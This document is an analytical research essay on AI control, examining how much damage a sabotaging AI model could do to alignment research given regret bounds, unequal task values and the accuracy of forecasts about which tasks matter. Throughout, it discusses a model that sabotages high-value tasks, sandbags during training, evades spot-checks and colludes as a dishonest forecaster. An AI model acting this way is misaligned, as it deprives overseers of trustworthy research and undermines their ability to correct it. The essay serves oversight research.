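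Unreliable feedback can slow learning in a similar way. Liu studies gradient descent when the loss has a limited slope but the feedback contains heavy-tailed noise. Over *T* decisions, the regret per decision falls like *T*<sup>1/p − 1</sup>, where *p* is between 1 and 2 and is lower for heavier tails. This rate describes the average over many hypothetical runs. Liu gives a negative result for ordinary gradient descent when the guarantee has to hold with high probability in a single run, which is all a company gets when it deploys a model.

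The loss can be small even when the bound is weak. A model that is aligned from the start loses nothing, however heavy the tail is. Orabona and Pál show that for any list of loss sizes, some sequence of losses with those sizes forces every algorithm to lose at least *D*/√8 times the square root of the sum of their squares. So no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller loss, but ordinary research may be far from the worst case. For example, the important tasks may resemble thousands of small ones the company has already trained the model on.

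Even so, the finer bound can't rule out a complete failure on the most valuable task, because the square root of the sum of the squared task values is never smaller than the largest value. In the earlier example of a thousand tasks, ten of them worth 100 each, the root is about 318, which is 16% of the total value and enough to cover the loss of three important tasks. If the experiment used to choose between two monitors accounted for half the total value, the model could ruin it without exceeding the bound.

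### When the correction comes too late

In theory, delay increases regret less than Christiano's formula suggests. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives a regret that grows with the square root of the sum of *T* and the total delay. If the feedback on every decision arrives 99 steps late, regret grows as √(100*T*), or 10√*T*, whereas Christiano's factor of *k* would make it about 100√*T*.

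No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) proves this by presenting each problem many times in a row and withholding feedback until the repeats are over. With 100 repeats, the learner faces only *T*/100 separate problems, but each mistake counts 100 times, so the regret is again about 10√*T*. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) finds that delay only adds to the regret if the losses come from a random process, but multiplies it if an adversary chooses them.

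Giving a model more work doesn't solve the problem if the retraining schedule stays the same. Suppose a company retrains its model once a month and judges it after six months. With ten times as many tasks, the model also makes ten times as many decisions before each correction, so *k*/*T* stays at 1/6. If the tasks have equal stakes, the milder bound is √(*k*/*T*), or 41% of the total value, whether the model does a thousand tasks or a million. To lower it, the company has to retrain more often or wait longer before judging the model.

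These formulas assume that the model can do better on later decisions. The safety team in the earlier example runs its deciding experiment once. If the model gives the wrong answer, the team may discover months later that it adopted the worse monitor. Retraining the model might improve the next such experiment, but the team may not have another one planned, and the worse monitor will have been in use all that time. A model can therefore meet the regret bound and still fail at the task the team most needed it to do well.

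For irreversible errors, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) requires the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the number of decisions, *T*, grows. This standard is much stricter, and a regret of √*T* fails it because the total keeps rising. The learner can ask a mentor for help, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. The paper suggests that if nobody can fill that role safely, it may be better not to use AI for the application.

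### Can the conditions be met in AI research?

The square-root bound holds for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so that moving downhill leads to the lowest point. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano acknowledged that he couldn't easily prove the bound for them, but he expected something similar in practice. He argued that if gradient descent fails to find the best model, this limits aligned and misaligned models alike, so a model should be compared with the best one that training can find. The experiments he knew of broadly fitted this picture, and he said he would change his mind if new ones didn't. But a company choosing between a model and a human researcher also needs to know how the two compare, which this argument doesn't cover.

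He also acknowledged that nobody can compute the true utilities, because the best decision may depend on facts that people don't learn until years later. He therefore settled for a model that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given people's beliefs at the time. This is a serious limitation for research, where the value of an experiment often depends on what it is meant to find out. If the company underestimates how much an experiment matters, retraining gives it too little weight.

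Buhl and colleagues try to meet the conditions in a hypothetical setup. An AI agent does research in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. AI systems debate whether each of the agent's actions was right, a model of human judgement picks the winner, and the developers retrain the agent every *k* steps. The final paper must pass several more debates before anyone uses it.

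Their version of the bound adds a term for errors that remain after training:

O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*)

Here ε′ is the fraction of outputs that are still wrong. The new term grows in proportion to *T*, so its average per decision doesn't shrink as decisions are added. A low error rate may not help much if value is spread unequally across tasks. In the 80/20 Pareto distribution, the top 0.1% of tasks hold 39% of the value, so a model that fails one task in a thousand could destroy 39% of the value by failing those tasks. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that the errors human judges miss tend to be the less serious ones, but they don't test this.

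They assume that every error is as harmful as possible and argue that producing a convincing false paper would take more bad actions than the agent could get through in one run. In effect, they divide an important project into many small decisions, none of which matters much alone. Even the deciding experiment could then be low-stakes, provided no single step can reverse its result. They leave open what should count as one action. They also need evidence that the agent isn't holding back during training but don't yet know how to get it, and they conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

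## How unequal is the value of research tasks?

The more unequal tasks are in value, the more a saboteur can destroy with a few acts, and the longer retraining takes to limit the loss. Economists and statisticians have measured inequality among inventions, patents, scientific papers and paid jobs, and AI researchers have recently tried to estimate how much individual innovations contributed to their field's progress. These units are all larger than tasks, so the results give a rough idea of how unequal research is, but applying them to single tasks takes further assumptions.

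### Inventions, papers and freelance jobs

A small fraction of inventions earns a large share of the returns. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compare eight sets of data on inventions and innovations by private firms and universities. The top 10% took between 48% and 93% of the returns. They conclude that nobody should judge a technology programme harshly for having many failed projects, since the few big successes matter much more. Supporting more projects doesn't remove the uncertainty, because even a large programme's total return depends heavily on whether it happens to include one of the rare successes.

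The value of patents is similarly unequal. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives figures from Pakes (1986), in which the top 10% of patents in France held 69% of the total value and the bottom half held only 2%. The same shares were 56% and 3% in the United Kingdom, and 47% and 7% in Germany. A lognormal distribution that matches the French top 10% would give the bottom half about 4%, and a matching Pareto distribution would give it 11%. The lognormal is closer to the French figure of 2%, but it still has too few nearly worthless patents.

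*Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer, 1997) uses patent holders' own value estimates for German patents from the application year 1977 that were kept in force for the full term. This excludes patents that lapsed early, most of which were probably worth less, so the sample covers the upper part of the distribution, where a Pareto is most likely to fit. Even there, the lognormal fitted better than the Pareto and a third distribution.

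The usual measure of a scientific paper's value is citations, the number of times later papers refer to it. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) analyses 415,229 papers from 1981. By June 1997, the average paper had 16 citations and the most cited had 8,904. The paper also analyses how many papers each of 401,445 mathematicians wrote, and finds an average of 7 and a maximum of 1,416.

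The value of paid work can at least be estimated from its price. To test how much remote work AI can do, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, including animations, building designs and data analyses. The people who had done the work reported its price. The mean was $633 and the median $200, but a few projects cost more than $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues report a total of $143,991, so a single $10,000 project would make up about 7% of it.

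These studies report different statistics, so the table gives the share of the top 1% for each. We estimated each share by assuming that the quantity is lognormal and using the spread σ that matches the reported figures. The shares are rough calculations, not published results.

| What researchers measured | Reported figures | σ | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | Top 10% hold 47% | 1.2 | 13% |
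| Inventions, least unequal set | Top 10% hold 48% | 1.2 | 14% |
| Papers per mathematician | Standard deviation is 2.3 times the mean | 1.4 | 17% |
| British patents | Top 10% hold 56% | 1.4 | 18% |
| Citations per paper | Standard deviation is 2.7 times the mean | 1.5 | 19% |
| Prices of freelance projects | Mean is 3.2 times the median | 1.5 | 21% |
| French patents | Top 10% hold 69% | 1.8 | 29% |
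| Inventions, most unequal set | Top 10% hold 93% | 2.8 | 67% |

Apart from the most unequal inventions, the shares lie between 13% and 29%. The earlier example, in which ten of a thousand tasks held half the value, is more unequal. If research tasks resembled papers or patents, a saboteur that reduced the top 1% from perfect work to 0 would destroy between 13% and 29% of the value, while *Q* would fall by only 0.01.

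### How much of AI progress rests on one or two innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without individual innovations to estimate how much each one reduced the training computation needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations reduced it by less than half.

Two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, mattered far more. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Chinchilla rule corrected how developers divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments to the amounts of computation in use in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything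 else combined about 2.6.

Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms, which turn products into sums, to split the credit. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, and the two innovations together account for 88%.

The total gain is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the total depends on how much faster Transformers improve with scale than LSTMs do. If the estimate of that difference is off by up to 25% in either direction, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the measured small-scale performance held fixed. The two innovations account for more than half of the logarithmic gain throughout that range.

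Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation "heroic" because it covers five orders of magnitude. The article discusses an earlier version of the estimate, which put the gain at over 20,000 times for a somewhat larger amount of computation. It also objects that Gundlach and colleagues gloss over improvements in training data, which it says may explain most of the progress.

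An experiment from September 2026 supports this objection. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the published training recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This suggests that a list of architectural innovations leaves out a large part of what researchers achieved. It doesn't contradict the finding about the Transformer, because the oldest recipe they tested, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models, and that they tested their models on fairly easy benchmarks.

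Gundlach and colleagues may have missed some innovations, which would lower the share of the top two. They compare their estimate with that of Ho and colleagues (2024), who put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. If many small improvements made up the whole difference between the two estimates, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for about 72% of the logarithmic gain. There may be no difference, since Whitfill (2025) argues that Ho and colleagues' estimate could be about ten times too high.

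Logarithms are only one way to divide the credit, and they make the smaller innovations look less important than they were. Another way is to calculate how much of the total gain would disappear without each innovation, assuming nobody else had found it. Without the Transformer, the gain would shrink from 3,360 times to about 9.5 times, a loss of 99.7%. Without the Chinchilla rule, 73% would disappear. Without any of the smaller innovations, which together account for only 12% of the logarithmic gain, 62% would disappear. These losses add up to more than 100% because each innovation multiplies the effect of the others.

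Even multiplying the innovations' separate effects overstates their combined value. In the small-scale tests, this method predicts that all the changes together would make training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, but they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. The value of an innovation therefore depends partly on which others are already in use. A handful of innovations is also far too few to show what distribution their values come from.

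### Why the extreme tail is hard to measure

The table of top shares assumed that value is lognormal. If it follows a Pareto distribution instead, the same figures for the top 10% imply larger shares at the very top. Under a Pareto distribution, as in the 80/20 rule, value is as unequal within any top group as it is across all tasks, whereas under a lognormal it becomes less unequal further up. The next table applies both distributions to the range that Scherer and Harhoff found.

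| Share held by the top 10% | Distribution | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Lognormal | 14% | 3% |
| 48% | Pareto | 23% | 11% |
| 93% | Lognormal | 67% | 37% |
| 93% | Pareto | 86% | 80% |

For a saboteur that ruins only one task in a thousand, the choice of distribution can more than triple the damage.

Pareto and lognormal distributions are very hard to tell apart. Researchers have often plotted their data on logarithmic axes, where the tail of a Pareto forms a straight line. But when Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 values from a Pareto, a lognormal and an exponential distribution this way, all three looked roughly straight, even though the exponential has a much thinner tail.

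Fitting a line to such a plot can also give badly wrong exponents. In simulated data with a true α of 1.5, two common versions of the method gave α = 0.5, which would make the average infinite. (Clauset and colleagues use Newman's convention, so their figures are 2.5 and 1.5.)

They recommend a stricter procedure, in which a researcher first finds the α that makes the observed values most probable, along with the minimum value above which the Pareto applies. The researcher then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted distribution and measures how far each lies from its own best fit. If no more than 10% of them fit as badly as the real data, the researcher rejects the Pareto. The last step is to compare how probable the data are under the Pareto and under alternatives such as the lognormal.

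Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as following power laws. Seventeen passed the first test, but the evidence for a power law over the alternatives was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files downloaded from the web. Citation counts and the number of papers per mathematician could follow either a power law or a lognormal.

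The fit for citations applies only to papers with at least 160 citations, which make up 0.8% of the sample. For these papers, Clauset and colleagues estimate α at 2.16. Earlier researchers had reported 1.9 and 1.5 from the same data. If α is 1.5, the most cited 1% of these papers would have 22% of the group's citations. If α is 2.16, they would have 8%.

A company that tried to measure its own tasks would have much less data. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of cases in the tail. If only ten tasks are valuable enough to be in the tail and the estimate of α is 1.5, the standard error is about 0.47. Within one standard error, α ranges from 1.03 to 1.97, and the top 1% of tasks could account for anywhere from 87% of the total value down to 10%.

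When the data don't show which of two distributions fits better, Clauset and colleagues suggest looking for a reason to expect one over the other. In research, a lognormal is fairly natural to expect because a task's value can be a product of several factors. For an experiment to choose between two monitors, these include how much better one monitor is, how likely the team was to choose wrongly without the experiment, and how widely the company will use the winner. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the product tends towards a lognormal. With only a few factors, though, the lognormal is an approximation, and it is least accurate in the extreme tail.

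Value probably also has an upper limit. No experiment on monitors can be worth more than the difference between having the best possible monitor and having the worst. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a cutoff, in which very large values are rarer than in a Pareto distribution, fitted almost a dozen of the 24 data sets better than a pure power law did. If the value of research tasks follows this pattern, the top 0.1% of tasks hold a smaller share of the total than the Pareto rows of the table suggest.

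### From projects to tasks

A patent or a paper is the result of many tasks. Knowing how unequal projects are doesn't settle how unequal their tasks are, because the value inside a project can be concentrated or spread out. Suppose a company has 100 projects, one of which holds half of all the value, while the other 99 share the rest equally. The share held by the top 1% of tasks then depends entirely on how the projects divide into tasks:

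| How the projects divide into tasks | Total tasks | Share held by the top 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks each, all equally valuable within a project | 1,000 | 50% |
| Ten tasks each, only one of which has any value | 1,000 | 55% |
| 1,000 equal tasks in the valuable project, ten equal tasks in each of the others | 1,990 | 1% |

To destroy half the value, a saboteur has to ruin ten tasks in the first case and one in the second. In the third, it has to ruin nearly a thousand tasks, although the projects are just as unequal as before.

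The freelance projects look most like the third case. They took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Dividing the mean price by the mean time gives about $22 an hour, and dividing the medians gives about $17. So the expensive projects seem to cost more mainly because they take longer. Nobody knows how much each hour contributed, but a long animation probably consists of many steps of similar worth, and its price is weak evidence of whether any one of them was decisive.

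These projects also probably understate how unequal the value of research tasks is, because Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take time to judge. Much of the value of research comes from such work, since an experiment matters only through what other people later do with its result.

Improvements in AI training data may also be spread over many tasks. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. They cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many of these improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. This search would be a long series of similar tests, most of which can fail without much harm. But some data work is highly concentrated. Recent text collections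 use a program to predict which documents will improve a model, and an error in it could affect the whole collection.

The Transformer's advantage depended on other people's work, though it looks like a single idea that carried most of the value. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at a modest level of performance and a 29-fold advantage at a higher one, and they estimate a roughly 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017. The idea became more valuable as developers used more computation. According to Patel and Han, much of model research consisted of making that increase possible, for example by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A calculation that credits the Transformer with a factor of 352 in 2023 therefore includes the value of years of engineering.

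A routine step can also matter more than it appears to. Gundlach and colleagues had to decide whether to train their LSTM with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The literature on LSTMs recommended it, but in a test the model's error was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. If they had followed the recommendation without testing it, they would have overstated the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Choosing this setting might take an afternoon, and few people would list it as an important task.

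The measures themselves differ from task value as well:

- Patent values reflect what an exclusive right is worth to its owner, which may be far less than what the invention is worth to everyone else.
- Citations measure attention, and a paper can attract many of them because it is wrong.
- Prices depend on what freelancers charge. A $200 repair might save a business, and a $10,000 video might never find an audience.
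- Patents and papers exist only where work produced something to record, so the data leave out many failed projects. Including them would make research look more unequal.

All of them also record outcomes, but a saboteur can act only on what it can foresee. Projects that ended up very unequal in value may have looked similar at the start.

None of these studies estimates the value of individual tasks in alignment research, so the 13% to 29% range for the top 1% is only a starting point for guesses about a safety team. For such a team, much depends on how many tasks could change an important decision on their own. In the earlier example, sixty of the thousand tasks relate to the comparison of the two monitors. If the team checks them thoroughly enough to catch a mistake in any one before the decision, none of them is worth much more than the others. But if an error in any of the sixty could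 reverse the result, each one carries the full value of the decision, and ruining one is as bad as ruining them all.

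## Can anyone tell in advance which tasks will matter?

The people who assign work and a model sabotaging it both have to guess which tasks will matter, because the value of research often becomes clear only long after it is done. The people can check only some of the work, so they need to know which tasks most deserve checking. The model can do the most damage with a few harmful acts if it targets the most valuable tasks.

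### What a good guess is worth

Targeting accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between advance guesses of tasks' importance and the logarithm of their true value. At *r* = 1 the guesses put every task in the right order, and at *r* = 0 they are no better than chance.

Suppose task value is lognormal with spread σ, and the guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The lognormal is a reasonable choice for research, since *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) lists it as one of the two prevailing models for citation counts. If someone picks the fraction *p* of tasks with the highest guesses, how much of the value do those tasks hold?

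Imagine drawing one dollar at random from the total value, instead of drawing a task. Valuable tasks come up more often this way. For a lognormal, the effect is to move the whole bell curve of log value up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The guesses follow log value with correlation *r*, so their curve moves up by *r*σ. The share of value in the chosen tasks is the chance that the randomly drawn dollar comes from a task whose guess is above the cutoff, which is

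*L* = Φ(*r*σ + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*))

At *r* = 1 this is the earlier formula for the top share, and at *r* = 0 it is simply *p*.

The table applies the formula with σ = 2. The second column, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, shows how often someone with that accuracy would correctly pick the more valuable of two random tasks. The last column shows how many tasks in a thousand they would have to pick, starting with the one they guess is most valuable, to reach half of the total value. All of these numbers are calculated rather than measured.

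| *r* | Pairs ranked correctly | Value in the top 1% by guess | Value in the top 5% by guess | Tasks in 1,000 needed to reach half the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 5% | 500 |
| 0.15 | 55% | 2% | 9% | 382 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 4% | 15% | 274 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 9% | 26% | 159 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 20% | 44% | 67 |
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 64% | 23 |

A saboteur that ranks two pairs of tasks in three correctly destroys only 9% of the value by ruining 1% of the tasks, a quarter of what it could destroy if it knew the true values. To destroy half the value, it has to ruin 159 tasks in a thousand, compared with 23 if it knew the true values. If it would otherwise have done perfect work, the uniform average *Q* then falls to 0.84, which is much easier to notice than a fall to 0.98. Poor foresight therefore makes targeted sabotage look more like diffuse sabotage. A saboteur also gains less from foresight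 when value is more evenly spread. With σ = 1.5, the 1% of tasks it guesses are most valuable hold 6% of the value at *r* = 0.5 and 20% at *r* = 1.

The formula also gives the share of value that a checker covers. If a team judges importance with an accuracy of 0.5 and checks the 5% of tasks it thinks most important, it covers 26% of the value. That is about five times what random checking would cover, but it leaves nearly three-quarters of the value unchecked.

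Those checks protect better against a saboteur when the checker and the saboteur make the same mistakes. If they rely on the same guesses, every task in the saboteur's top 1% is also in the checker's top 5%. If both have an accuracy of 0.5 but their errors are unrelated, the checker covers only about 42% of the value the saboteur targets. Assuming a check always repairs the work, the damage then falls from 9% of the total value to about 5%.

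### How well experts predict the value of research

Panels of scientists score grant applications before the research begins, so researchers can compare the scores with what the grants went on to produce. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, ranks applications by percentile, with 0 as the best score, and mostly funds them in that order. Two economists took 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the citations the resulting papers received by 2013. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, the gap was still 14.8%, so the reviewers saw something in the proposals that the applicants' careers didn't show. The reviewers also had some ability to spot exceptional work. In the same adjusted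 comparison, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would pick the more cited grant 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

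The disagreement is mostly about what to call a weak relationship. The average grant in the larger sample received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 18.6% is about 54 citations, or roughly a tenth of the standard deviation, which means a correlation of about 0.1. That explains about 1% of the variation, which is what Fang and colleagues found. The scores do carry information, as the economists showed, but the reanalysis showed that it isn't enough to rank good proposals against one another.

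Both analyses also leave out the applications the NIH rejected, which makes reviewers look worse than they are. Weak proposals are the easiest to recognise, but nobody knows what they would have produced. Suppose the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later results across all applications, and both followed bell curves. Among the best-scoring fifth, the correlation would be only 0.26, because the scores in that group are close together. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell extremely strong applications from the rest.

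These results allow a rough estimate of *r*. In the lognormal model, a guess one standard deviation higher multiplies the expected value by *e*<sup>*r*σ</sup>. For the grants this factor is about 1.23. Their mean of 291 citations and median of 116 imply a σ of about 1.4, so *r* is about 0.15 among funded grants. If the funded grants were the best-scoring fifth, *r* would be about 0.3 across all applications. Where σ = 2, a saboteur who predicts a task's value as well as a grant panel does could then destroy between 2% and 4% of the total value by ruining 1% of the tasks. However, a task that feeds into a decision next month should be easier to judge than a grant, which pays for years of work whose results nobody has seen.

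A scientist's past work is a limited guide too. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* that some scientists consistently write more influential papers, but that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any one in the sequence of papers they publish. Knowing who is doing the work therefore helps to predict its value, but their career stage doesn't help to predict when their most cited paper will come.

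Some research goes unrecognised for decades. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015) studies "Sleeping Beauties", papers that attract almost no attention for a long time and then suddenly a great deal. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) notes that models of how citations build up can't predict this late recognition, and that the most extreme cases often become important outside the discipline that published them. Waiting for early citations doesn't help much either, since *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) finds that papers with exceptional long-term impact seem to be the hardest to recognise from them.

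Sleeping Beauties matter less to a safety team than to science as a whole. If nobody can see a result's value for thirty years, a saboteur can't target it, and a team choosing a monitor this year isn't relying on it. But they do show that even a carefully made list of important tasks can leave out some of the most valuable ones.

### How well language models predict research

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models can forecast research results, in several cases against human experts. The models often score higher, but the human scores are sometimes so low that beating them is little evidence of forecasting skill.

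Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the better idea in about 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. But that is a difference of only seven pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. Without the training, the leading models of the time also did no better than chance.

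Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would be more successful. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Their dataset leaves out pairs with close outcomes, which are probably harder to predict.

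If those pairs had been random, an accuracy of 77% would correspond to an *r* of 0.75. That would be far better than a grant panel does, but benchmark success is a much narrower thing to predict than the value of a piece of research.

Two other tests come closer to measuring value. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 81.6% of the time with no special training. Here, too, the papers in each pair had clearly different citation counts.

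The other test removed most of the clues. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced published studies to their research question and theoretical framing, then asked models and journal editors which of four tiers of journal had published each one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, a small model trained on past publications scored 59.2%, the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and board members scored 41.6%, and 11 general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The editors agreed with one another barely more often than chance. However, a journal's tier reflects what its editors thought of a study, which may differ from how valuable the study turned out to be.

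In the natural sciences, the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes a test in which people and models choose between a real abstract and a copy with a changed result. Models beat neuroscientists on this test by a large margin, according to the follow-up study *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*.

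*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which ask for a number or an explanation. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to get right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported.

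A saboteur that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones would waste many of its few harmful acts. But this weakness may not last. The newest models in the SciPredict test date from late 2025, and the small models that Gong and colleagues trained were more confident when they were right.

The most recent evidence comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which scores models on the results of the experiments they choose. A model gets an AI research problem and a limited amount of computation, then decides which experiments to run while a second model writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used their best attempt on each problem as the human baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computation than the baseline to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

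Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. Random variation between runs limits how well any forecaster can do. The best models have closed about half the gap between a simple forecaster that repeats the previous score and that limit.

None of these tests requires judging how much a task matters, which depends on what decision its result could change. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they don't test the choice of which problems are worth solving. So the evidence supports the claim that models can rival experts at predicting what will work, but it doesn't show whether they can tell which work is important.

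### Tasks that matter more than they seem to

A task's importance often comes from other tasks that depend on it, and its description may not mention them. Suppose the safety team uses a short function to read the logs of 40 experiments worth 5 each, and someone asks the model to fix that function. The request looks like the many small repairs worth 1 each, but an unnoticed error could spoil work worth 200.

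Anyone who judges the task from its description would get this wrong. But a person or model with access to the code can search for everything that uses the function, and the number of uses is a better guide to its importance than a forecast. That number is only an upper limit on the damage, because a broken function often fails obviously and somebody repairs it within the hour.

Other tasks matter because a project can't succeed without them. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of each step, multiplied together, so one very bad step can ruin the product and extra effort on other steps can't make up for it.

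Suppose all sixty tasks in the comparison of the two monitors have to be right for the comparison to be worth anything. If the project is worth *V* and each task has an independent chance *c* of being right, the expected value is

*V* × *c*<sup>60</sup>

Getting one particular task right instead of wrong adds *V* × *c*<sup>59</sup>, because it helps only if the other 59 are also right. This is 55% of *V* at *c* = 0.99, but only 5% at *c* = 0.95, because the project would probably have failed anyway. A saboteur can therefore destroy more value with one bad step when the team does the rest of the work better.

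At *c* = 0.99, each of the sixty tasks is worth 55% of the project, so their values add up to 33 times the value of the whole project. Counting such a project as one large task makes more sense when calculating value-weighted usefulness *U*.

Every step matters in a project like this, so a saboteur only has to know that the project matters, which is usually much easier to find out than the importance of a particular step. A checker who inspects individual steps has the harder job of covering all sixty, but one who independently repeats the whole comparison can catch an error in any step without having to guess where it is.

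Most research projects are less fragile than a shuttle launch, because a team can rerun a failed step and a wrong intermediate result often looks odd enough for someone to investigate. Kremer's model fits best where errors stay hidden until the end and the team has only one chance to act on the result.

Sometimes the most important task is easy to identify. The experiment that decides between the two monitors would probably come with a plan, a deadline and a note explaining what depends on it. If that experiment accounts for half the total value, a model that reads the note can immediately locate half the value, even if it can't rank the other 999 tasks. A single figure for *r* doesn't capture this, because someone's guesses can be nearly useless for most tasks but still correctly identify the most valuable one.

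The team could leave out the note, but the work might suffer. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something similar on four of their problems by withholding the measure of success and the data for checking progress against it. The advantage of Claude Opus 5.0 over the experts' baseline fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so the model became about half as efficient. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and hiding how a task will be scored is different from hiding why it matters. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing ones, and Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. A capable model may therefore work out much of what a team leaves unsaid, because it needs that information to do the job well.

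### Who is likely to know more

People currently have a better view than models of what research is for. They set the priorities, attend the meetings where decisions are made and know which results their managers are waiting for. A model that receives one task at a time has little of this context. Anthropic has argued that opportunities for high-impact sabotage are hard for a model to identify.

A team can also wait to decide what to check until it is about to rely on a result, while a saboteur has to choose its targets as it does the work. By then the team knows which experiments gave surprising results and which ones nobody will use. If waiting raises the team's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75, the same number of checks in the table above covers 44% of the value instead of 26%. Waiting works less well for shared code, which may have affected dozens of results before anyone looks at it again.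 It doesn't help if the team uses results as soon as they arrive.

The model has advantages of its own. It may have read the whole code base, including parts that no one on the team remembers. If many copies of it work across a company and share notes, they may find links between projects that the individual teams miss. The model also doesn't have to search for the tasks it did badly on purpose, as the checkers do.

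Better forecasting tools could help either the company or the saboteur. The models trained by Wen and colleagues and by Mule and colleagues predict results better than most of the general-purpose models they were compared with. A company could use such a tool to choose what to check, but it would need some assurance that the tool is honest. A forecaster that shares its training with the suspected saboteur might also share its motives, and could then list important tasks as unimportant so that they go unchecked.

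The balance would shift toward models if they began to plan the research. A model that writes the list of experiments may have more information about why each one is on it than people who only approve the list. By one measure, models are quickly getting better at the skill this requires. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

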